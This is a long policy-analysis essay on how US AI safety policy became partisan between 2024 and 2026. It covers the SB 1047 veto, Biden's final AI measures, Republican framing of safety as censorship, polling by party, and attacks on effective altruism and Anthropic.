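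Other parts of the letter resemble what Trump's officials said later. Lofgren and Eshoo warned, as Vance would in Paris, that a few big companies might use the rules to protect their power. They wrote that America's lead over China was "by no means guaranteed". They also complained that the bill dealt with "speculative" misuse and neglected demonstrable harms, such as scams and fake pornography. On this point they were more skeptical than Lutnick, who later counted biological and chemical dangers among his "demonstrable risks".

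In the decision model, most of these are doubts that the bill would work (e) or worries about its downside (C). Lofgren and Eshoo may also have had a fairly low p. In a footnote, they said that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of sudden new abilities and "sparks" of general intelligence in language models.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He objected mainly that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to cover. A small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

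The objection about small models has some merit, but it supports adding them to the bill rather than exempting the large ones. The objection about high-risk settings applies better to harms like biased hiring than to the ones Wiener's bill addressed, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous regardless of where its developer intended it to be used.

Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. This is more believable because it weakened his case for a veto, though he also had a reason to reassure the bill's many supporters. He opened the message with the economic stakes, noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He seems to have vetoed the bill both because safety had become a lower priority and because he sincerely doubted its design.

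SB 1047 divided Democrats from each other more than it divided them from Republicans, so the veto doesn't show that the party as a whole had turned against AI safety. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, was a Democrat, and so were most of the legislators who passed it. Wiener said the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Legal Dive). The bill's opponents in Congress all represented California, so they had local employers to consider. One of its best-known supporters, according to KQED, was Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that summer.

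### Biden's last measures

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Parts of it resemble the Action Plan that Trump's advisers wrote nine months later. Biden warned that the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". He declared bringing in skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority, and he told his staff to speed up permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took the memorandum as proof that the administration was serious about the danger of losing the AI race.

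But Biden also gave the AI Safety Institute more to do. He made it the government's main contact with companies for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden's list therefore included loss of control, which Lutnick's left out. The Department of Energy was to develop tests for nuclear risks, and the institute was to report to the president every year.

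All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office, so his successor would decide whether to finish the work.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024). He said that the American lead was "not guaranteed" and that the country might need "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of new clean power to keep it. He also argued that tests and standards would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies move faster, because people are slow to adopt a technology they don't trust. He admitted that this was "a little bit counterintuitive" and gave the example of the early railroads, where safety standards allowed trains to run at higher speeds.

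If Sullivan was right, C for a testing program is small or even negative, and competition with China is a reason to test models. Vance and the Action Plan usually treated regulation as something that slowed the country down. Sullivan supported his claim with an analogy and no data, and the claim was convenient for an administration that wanted both speed and safety. It also fits testing better than it fits a rule that could delay a release. But he worried about the same rival and drew a different conclusion, so rivalry with China cannot explain the 2025 turn unless we also know why officials stopped believing that safety helped them compete.

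On 14 January 2025, in his last full week as president, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for very large AI data centers. The companies had to pay for the construction, bring clean power, meet security standards and help the government assess the national security risks of models developed on the sites. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office but left this one in place until July, when he replaced it with an order that also offered federal land and sped up permits.

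The other step was a Commerce Department rule on exports of advanced AI chips, which Sullivan had previewed in October as a plan to "protect and promote". Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries remained shut out. The department also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The aim was mainly to keep the strongest AI in the United States and friendly countries. The rule also had a narrow safety benefit, since a foreign government or criminal who stole a model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards. Trump's administration dropped the rule in May.

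### What a Harris administration might have done

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes the main argument for continuity between Biden and Trump. It says that by late 2024 Biden's officials had begun to treat enabling the AI industry as the government's primary role. One of its examples is a public program to share computing power with researchers, which officials had first presented as a counterweight to the biggest companies. In the October memorandum, Biden made the program part of a plan to keep the country competitive. The institute expected the policies Biden had set in motion to accelerate under Trump.

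This argument is more convincing about industrial policy (government help for a chosen industry) than about safety, because a government can subsidize an industry and also test its products, as Biden's was doing. The AI Now Institute itself regards Trump's attack on regulation as far more severe than anything before it.

The last column of this table is a judgement about what Kamala Harris would have done if she had won, based on what Biden's officials had done by January 2025.

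| Measure in 2025 | Nearest precedent under Biden | Would Harris have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and federal land for data centers | The October memorandum and the January order | Very likely, with more conditions on clean energy |
| Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | The October memorandum | Almost certainly, with loss of control included |
| Describing AI policy as a race with China | Sullivan's speech | Very likely, though less often |
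| Taking "safety" out of the institute's name | None | Probably not |
| Revoking the reporting rules for frontier developers | None | Very unlikely |
| An executive order against "woke AI" | None | Almost certainly not |
| Blocking state AI laws | None from Biden, though some Democrats wanted states to defer to Congress | Unlikely without a federal law in their place |

A year after signing the executive order that contained the reporting rules, Biden was still building on it. He wrote the October memorandum to carry out part of that order, and he described the memorandum's testing program as consistent with the order.

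The Biden and Trump administrations wanted nearly opposite things on "woke AI". Biden asked the AI Safety Institute to consider discrimination and bias in its voluntary tests, while Trump's officials saw much of that work as politically biased itself. Harris would probably have gone further than Biden. In London in November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit, she called existential threats from AI "profound" but insisted that governments also act on harms people were already suffering, and went on to talk about faulty and discriminatory systems.

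State laws are the hardest case, because a few Democrats had already argued for something like preemption, the use of federal power to block or override state laws. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had often defended California's laws against Congress, but that states should defer to Congress on the subjects in SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said again that this was an issue for the federal government (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed a major AI law in 2024 and by August 2025 supported a federal moratorium on such laws, as Kraus notes. But Lofgren and Eshoo wanted states to defer to federal rules they expected Congress to write, whereas in 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing any federal ones to replace them.

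These judgements could be wrong in either direction. Harris would have faced a Republican Congress, stronger Chinese models and a much larger investment boom, all of which might have led her to put more weight on growth than Biden had. She might also have let the testing program shrink for lack of money, since Congress had never given it much. Those pressures seem less likely to have led her to revoke rules that only required companies to provide information.

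## How AI safety came to be seen as a Democratic cause

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, within two months of Biden's signing his main AI order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). Cancelling the order would also end its rules on reporting dangerous models, which had nothing to do with censorship.

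An issue often starts to become partisan through this kind of guilt by association. Few politicians, and fewer voters, have a settled opinion on whether a company should report the results of its red-team tests, but they do have opinions on racial equity and on who should decide what counts as misinformation. If they first hear of AI safety alongside those subjects, they can judge it by what they think of them. Party leaders then take a position and their supporters adopt it. Eventually a politician can oppose AI safety without looking at what any particular measure would do.

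### How the association formed

Biden put much of the package together himself. Early in his order, he listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as harms that AI could make worse, ahead of risks to national security. In the civil rights passage, he promised not to tolerate AI that disadvantaged people "too often denied equal opportunity and justice". He also told the Commerce Department to look for ways to label and detect AI-generated content, which a suspicious reader could take as a first step toward policing speech online. The title "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" covered all of these provisions as well as the rules on weapons.

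Safety and fairness had been grouped together before the order. Congress asked NIST for guidance on AI risk in a 2020 law, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists both "safe" and "fair" among the qualities that make a system trustworthy. This grouping is sensible for a company that screens job applicants with AI, which needs to know both whether the software works and whether it discriminates. But it meant that people worried about engineered pathogens used the same vocabulary as people worried about biased hiring, and later shared their political fate.

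In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Biden's large unilateral order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan work in Congress. He is partly right, since an executive order is associated with one president, but the work in Congress continued. The bipartisan Senate roadmap came out six months after the order, and the House task force reported seven months after that.

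In February 2024 critics got a much better example than anything in the order. When users asked Google's Gemini model for pictures of historical figures, it produced popes, Vikings and Nazi soldiers whose race or sex was implausible. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. No government rule had required the tuning. Trump had made his promise two months earlier, so the pictures did not start the Republican hostility. But they made it much easier to spread, because the problem was obvious to anyone who saw them, unlike the results of biosecurity tests, which few people ever see.

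Repealing Biden's executive order on AI became Republican policy in July 2024. In its platform, quoted by Defense One (2024), the party called the order "dangerous" and said that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans pledged instead to support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The pledge did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A Republican candidate who wanted to keep the order's reporting rules would now have had to oppose the party's platform.

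### "Safety" as censorship

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, extended the charge of censorship to the testing of frontier models. On 21 November 2024 he asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. According to the news site FedScoop, he cited, among other things, a conference the group had planned with Britain's AI Safety Institute. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he also complained that Biden's officials had agreed with Britain to align how they evaluate models, and accused European governments of targeting Musk's company X for not censoring alleged misinformation. Checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack is very different from taking down posts, but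 Cruz presented both as foreign interference. In July 2026 six House Republicans asked for another investigation of foreign influence on AI policy, according to Rep. Gooden's office.

On 7 April 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit that works on data and AI policy. His staff called the group a "woke AI nonprofit" in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he put "safety" in quotation marks and said the real aim was a regulatory framework "that could be used for policing speech". He demanded every document the group had on the AI Safety Institute since February 2024.

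Cruz's evidence was about bias. The group had accepted federal grants to support "the equitable use of AI" and had joined the institute's consortium of outside organizations, which worked on fairness among other things. In a footnote, Cruz cited a 2024 NIST guide that counts hateful language and stereotypes among the risks of generative AI. He did not mention that the guide's list begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He also mixed the language of catastrophe with the argument over bias by quoting the phrase "catastrophic events" in a sentence about discrimination laws.

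The dispute also involved a real disagreement about policy. The state bills that the group had influenced generally required developers to share information with the businesses using their systems, and required those businesses to assess the risk of discrimination. According to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, free-market groups thought this would slow innovation, while consumer groups thought the bills had too many loopholes. The Texas bill that Cruz attacked as left-wing had a Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione. A person could oppose all these bills and still want the government to test models for biological risks.

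Cruz also accused the group of hiding its past, because it had removed Biden's AI order from the title of an old press release. The group may have had a financial motive, since Trump had told agencies to end equity-related grants. The change is still a small sign that supporting the order had become a liability in Washington.

On 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, Trump turned the complaint into purchasing rules. His order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). FedScoop reported that a senior official called DEI the "main" target. The order's first example of a biased model is plainly Gemini, though Trump did not name it. He also called DEI "an existential threat to reliable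 AI", while safety researchers usually use "existential threat" to refer to human extinction.

The order's rules are milder than its language. A company can meet the requirement to be open about its model's ideological judgments by disclosing the standing instructions it gives the model, and Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems. He also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models on the private market. The order may still have effects outside the government, because the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) pointed out. Nothing in the order prevents an administration from also testing models for dangerous capabilities. The order also shows that Trump was willing to put conditions on AI developers when the harm was one his party cared about.

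The Action Plan's instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework has been slow to take effect. In July 2026 the text on NIST's website still gave priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks, and in August NIST still described the revision as in progress. Neither version binds any company, so the instruction probably mattered more as a message to Republicans than as policy.

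By December 2025 Trump was making the same charge against state laws. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained that states increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models, and gave Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as his example. He also complained that differing state laws are hard on start-ups and that some states regulate beyond their borders, so the accusation of bias supported an argument that was mostly about business.

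### Legislators before AI had a party

State politicians had earlier regulated AI without dividing by party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff investigated this in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, using a survey and case studies. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states responded. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When given two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one saying that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the one saying that these risks would not be too hard to address.

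This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the true gap on that question could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points in one direction to 22 in the other. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and legislators who answer surveys about AI may not be typical of legislators in general.

The parties differed much more about remedies. Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's AI capacity and expertise. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, as opposed to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. These gaps are large enough to take seriously even in a small sample.

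Jacobson and colleagues then traced four laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identified four "partisan triggers": how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area the issue falls into.

A 2019 Idaho law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial shows how much the definition of a problem can matter. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that there was a problem. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement that the tools be free of bias and kept one that let the public inspect them. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, which the software threatened, had also helped by working on the bill.

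In Illinois, some Republicans' support for regulating AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, legislators debated an amendment that would require some employers to report applicants' race. A group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

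Colorado had one law of each kind. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms, while insurers and chambers of commerce opposed it or wanted major changes. No academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. A 2022 bill was arguably tougher, since it paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics and some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill supported it. The paper suggests it helped that the bill covered schools as well as policing, an issue on which the parties have fixed positions.

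Biden's 2023 executive order contained several of these triggers. It defined part of the problem as discrimination, required some companies to report to the government, and brought AI into existing fights over equity and speech. The comparison with the four state laws is imperfect because they all predate ChatGPT and concern everyday uses of AI. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that passed, so they could not tell whether party conflict had stopped others.

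Local officials were moving closer together shortly before Biden signed. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and towns in 2022 and 504 in mid-2023. The share of Republicans who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while the Democratic share rose from 75% to 84%. The gap therefore halved, from 32 points to 16. (Three of the four researchers were affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, the nonprofit that Cruz later accused.)

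Officials from both parties also expected much the same harms and benefits from AI, and differed mainly over policy. In the decision model above, party seems to have affected the perceived downside of regulation (C) or its expected effectiveness (e) more than the probability of harm (p). But the survey ended months before Biden's order, so it cannot show whether the parties later moved apart again.

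### Voters stayed worried

Public opinion surveys cover the later period. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported two Pew Research Center polls. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* covered a poll of 1,330 adults in early 2026 by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The Washington Times (2026) covered the Axios Harris poll on company reputations.

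| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |
| Axios Harris, 2026 | View of AI grew more positive in the past year | 44% | 35% |

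Republican voters did not push their leaders into opposing AI safety. In 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of Democrats. In its 2024 platform, the party nevertheless promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI risk.

Some Republicans have since followed their leaders. Republican concern about AI fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, while Democratic concern rose by 5. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, but only a third of them trusted the European Union to, compared with 54% of Democrats. Much of this may just reflect who was president. Republicans who trust Trump's government to regulate AI well don't necessarily want it to regulate less.

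The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is hard to reconcile with ScienceBlog's statement that they wanted more regulation "in roughly equal measure". Still, a majority of Republicans thought a Republican government had done too little. AI also seems less tied to party than other issues. 24% of Americans thought Harris and Trump would have handled AI about equally well, compared with only 7% for immigration.

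The clearest recent change is in how people see AI companies. OpenAI's reputation was one point better among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points better in 2026. Nvidia and Meta also had growing gaps in the same direction, while Anthropic's gap was one point. So the AI industry was starting to look Republican after AI safety had come to look Democratic. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, which found that beliefs about AI's effects on jobs and prices already line up with party preference. All of these polls concern AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how the public sees catastrophic risk.

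### The Republicans who wanted regulation

Some Republican politicians stayed closer to these voters. They were mostly populists, who distrust big companies and are willing to use government against them. In 2023 Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licenses for the developers of powerful models. In September 2025 the two introduced a bill that was much stricter than Biden's reporting rules. It would make developers take part in a federal testing program before releasing their most advanced systems, and loss of control was among the dangers the program would study.

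Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted federal rules to protect children and artists. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, campaigned against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

These politicians talked about children, workers and the power of technology companies, and hardly ever about equity. That fits what Jacobson and colleagues saw in Idaho, where Republicans accepted a rule once its sponsor justified it differently. AI safety was therefore only partly seen as a Democratic cause, and Republicans could still propose strict AI regulation in 2025 as long as it didn't sound like Biden's. But that year the populists were much more successful at blocking bills than at shaping White House policy.

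### Did the party label cause the turn?

The Democratic label explains why Trump revoked Biden's order better than it explains why he didn't keep the order's reporting rules. He could have cancelled the passages on equity and reissued the rules under a title about national security. He similarly replaced Biden's order on data centers with one of his own, and Lutnick kept the government's model testers under a new name. The reporting rules covered weapons and cyberattacks, which the White House itself considered serious risks, so someone must have had another reason for wanting them gone, such as a dislike of regulation or a wish to help AI companies.

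An older difference between the parties may partly explain this. Republican legislators were already much less supportive of formal AI regulation than Democrats in 2021 and 2022, before "safety" had become a partisan word. A Republican president might well have dropped compulsory reporting even if Biden had never mentioned equity. Britain's Labour government also turned away from AI safety, though less sharply, although it had no reason to see safety as a rival party's cause.

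AI safety's association with Democrats did make it less politically risky for Republican officials to abandon it. In the earlier example of compulsory tests, an official would drop the tests if he valued avoiding trouble from his own party at more than $1 billion, even if his estimate of the danger stayed the same. A Republican official who defended a Biden safety program in 2025 could expect criticism from Cruz. One who scrapped it risked little, because the Republican voters who worried about AI mostly trusted Trump to deal with it.

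The partisan label also let officials avoid the question of how large the risk was. Someone who believes "safety" is a cover for censorship can ignore a warning about biological weapons without deciding whether it is true. This is probably how the label did the most damage, and it would explain why so few Republicans argued that the catastrophic risks were small.

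## The backlash against effective altruism

Republicans who disliked the subjects that AI safety covered could also object to its funders. The largest was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation closely aligned with effective altruism. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The effective altruism movement is small, but it supported much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, the groups that campaigned about it and the specialists who advised Congress. Discrediting the movement could therefore cast doubt on all of their work.

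### How an attack on the funders could change policy

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, traced Open Philanthropy's funding of policy organizations. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a technology think tank. In the spring of 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the think tank RAND for work on AI and biosecurity. It had also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. All three senators leading on AI legislation with Schumer had a Horizon fellow.

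RAND also helped write Biden's AI order. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). They had worked especially on the section with the reporting rules for frontier developers.

Few officials can judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous, so their risk estimates depend on whom they trust. Suppose an official puts the chance of a major AI disaster at 1% and then hears an expert's warning. He thinks an honest expert would give that warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so by Bayes' rule his estimate should rise to about 3.9%. Then he reads that the expert's funder likes alarming results, and decides there is an even chance that the expert would have given the warning whether or not the danger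 was real. The warning is now only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real (90% against 60%), so his estimate should rise only to 1.5%. In the earlier example, compulsory tests were worth their cost above 1.6%, so he would now drop them even though he has learned nothing new about AI.

This reasoning is sound if the suspicion is justified. But distrust can at most justify ignoring the warning. It gives the official no reason to go below the 1% he started with.

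### Before Trump's return

Effective altruism's reputation first suffered when major donor Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, calls him the movement's former "standard bearer". A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, so the scandal didn't stop governments from taking up AI safety.

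Politico's investigation came out less than three weeks before the summit. The main critics it quoted were researchers who wanted more regulation of existing AI. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction".

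Three days later the investor Marc Andreessen, who would back Trump in 2024, attacked from the opposite side. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He did not name effective altruism, but his list of "patron saints" included a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement whose name parodies effective altruism. In the decision model, Andreessen was claiming that C, the downside of restraint, includes many deaths.

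On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and both women left the board. Many people in the industry concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed one of the world's most valuable start-ups to slow AI down. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI later found that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development, but by then that belief had spread. Senator Ted Cruz cited McCauley, who also worked at RAND, as evidence of RAND's ties to AI companies.

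In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the new AI Safety Institute. They wanted open competition for the money and complained that much AI safety research had not had proper outside review. The letter named no recipients, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, another Politico report, found that RAND was one of the recipients and that the letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review. The committee leaders objected to how NIST chose and checked research, not to the government studying AI risk.

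Cruz went further in a July 2024 letter to the commerce secretary, also on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. He cited Politico's investigation, named Moskovitz as a leader of effective altruism, and demanded details of everyone outside groups had placed in the department. He said the fellows were advancing big AI companies' "anti-competitive agenda", and he called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that could justify censorship. Although Raji and Venkatasubramanian had criticized the network for neglecting bias, Cruz used the same reporting to attack work on bias.

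### The critics' case and the replies

The funding was concentrated. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen skeptical researchers said that the funded staff were skewing how policymakers talked about AI safety. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the program does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He added that Congress needs experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. This only partly answers the criticism, because a donor who funds one side of an argument can make it sound more popular than it is without changing anyone's mind.

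The money does not seem to have reliably produced the results its funders wanted, though. Three of the four senators who wrote the 2024 Senate roadmap had Horizon fellows, yet the roadmap left almost every decision about safety to others. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with and without language models. The plans made with AI were not measurably more workable, a finding that would not have helped a funder trying to raise alarm.

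The critics had a stronger case about disclosure. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent allies a proposal for licensing AI developers that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet"; RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said the fellowship valued ideological diversity. That language later disappeared from Horizon's page about the program. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that some RAND employees feared the organization had become a vehicle for effective altruism's ideas.

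Some of the ties were also financial. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee the company while he was urging Congress to license AI developers. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. That removes most of his personal financial motive, but the charity still has more to spend if Anthropic does well.

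Some of the connections were proper. Benjamin Buchanan, who came to Biden's White House from Georgetown's CSET, helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Georgetown paid his salary and the government reimbursed the university, but he told the *Examiner* that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

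Venkatasubramanian also asked how likely the predicted disasters were and how certain anyone could be. These were fair questions in 2023, and RAND's experiment suggests that he was right to doubt how much the models of that time would help an attacker. But later evidence is more worrying, including the trend that Britain's institute found in models' chemistry and biology skills. Open Philanthropy's funding also can't explain all expert concern, because Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers from across the field, few of whom can have depended on the foundation.

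### Sacks and Anthropic

Trump had already revoked Biden's order and published the Action Plan when Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025. Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark described his fear of the technology Anthropic was building. Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

A large company can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its rivals more. Anthropic had backed a California law on frontier models the month before, and it can afford lawyers that a start-up cannot. But the law's main duties fall on the biggest developers, including Anthropic. Clark had also opposed licensing, the form of regulation most likely to protect established companies, saying in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, had similarly argued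 to Politico that rules for frontier models would favor smaller firms building less dangerous systems. These facts make it less likely that the support for regulation was a strategy to protect established companies, but they don't rule it out.

In November Sacks turned to the movement itself, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. It includes money for research into the risk as well as advocacy, so not all of it went to influencing public opinion.

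Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Those figures match an Ipsos survey in which Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%) were about as doubtful as the United States. There is no sign of a billion-dollar campaign in either country. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors emphasize.

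Sacks's two charges are also hard to reconcile. He accuses Anthropic of inventing fears to hurt its competitors, but if its leaders belong to a doomsday movement, as he claims, they probably believe their own warnings.

The quarrel with Anthropic became official policy on 27 February 2026, when Trump said he would shut the company out of the federal government after it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. He also called it "woke" and "leftwing", as Ma (2026) reported for Fortune. In a post reproduced in *Department of War* on the Effective Altruism Forum, defense secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), talks had failed over two uses the company wanted to exclude, mass surveillance of Americans and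 fully autonomous weapons.

Two months later the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The department did not give that reason. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still being onboarded. Whoever selected Burns evidently did not consider his work at Anthropic disqualifying, even after Hegseth's attack.

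On 9 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that several AI chief executives then called for a slowdown. Within a week the Pentagon had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump was calling the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". Officials had rarely denied the risk so directly in 2025.

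For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by an outside Trump adviser that was circulating in the White House. The memo placed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the foundation of effective altruism. In fact two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started the movement in 2009, and Amodei says he isn't a member. But he once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy and the husband of Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

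In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. They don't seem to have convinced the public, since 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The movement has enemies on the left too. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accused it of giving Silicon Valley's elite an excuse to hoard wealth.

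### Decisions that officials blamed on the movement

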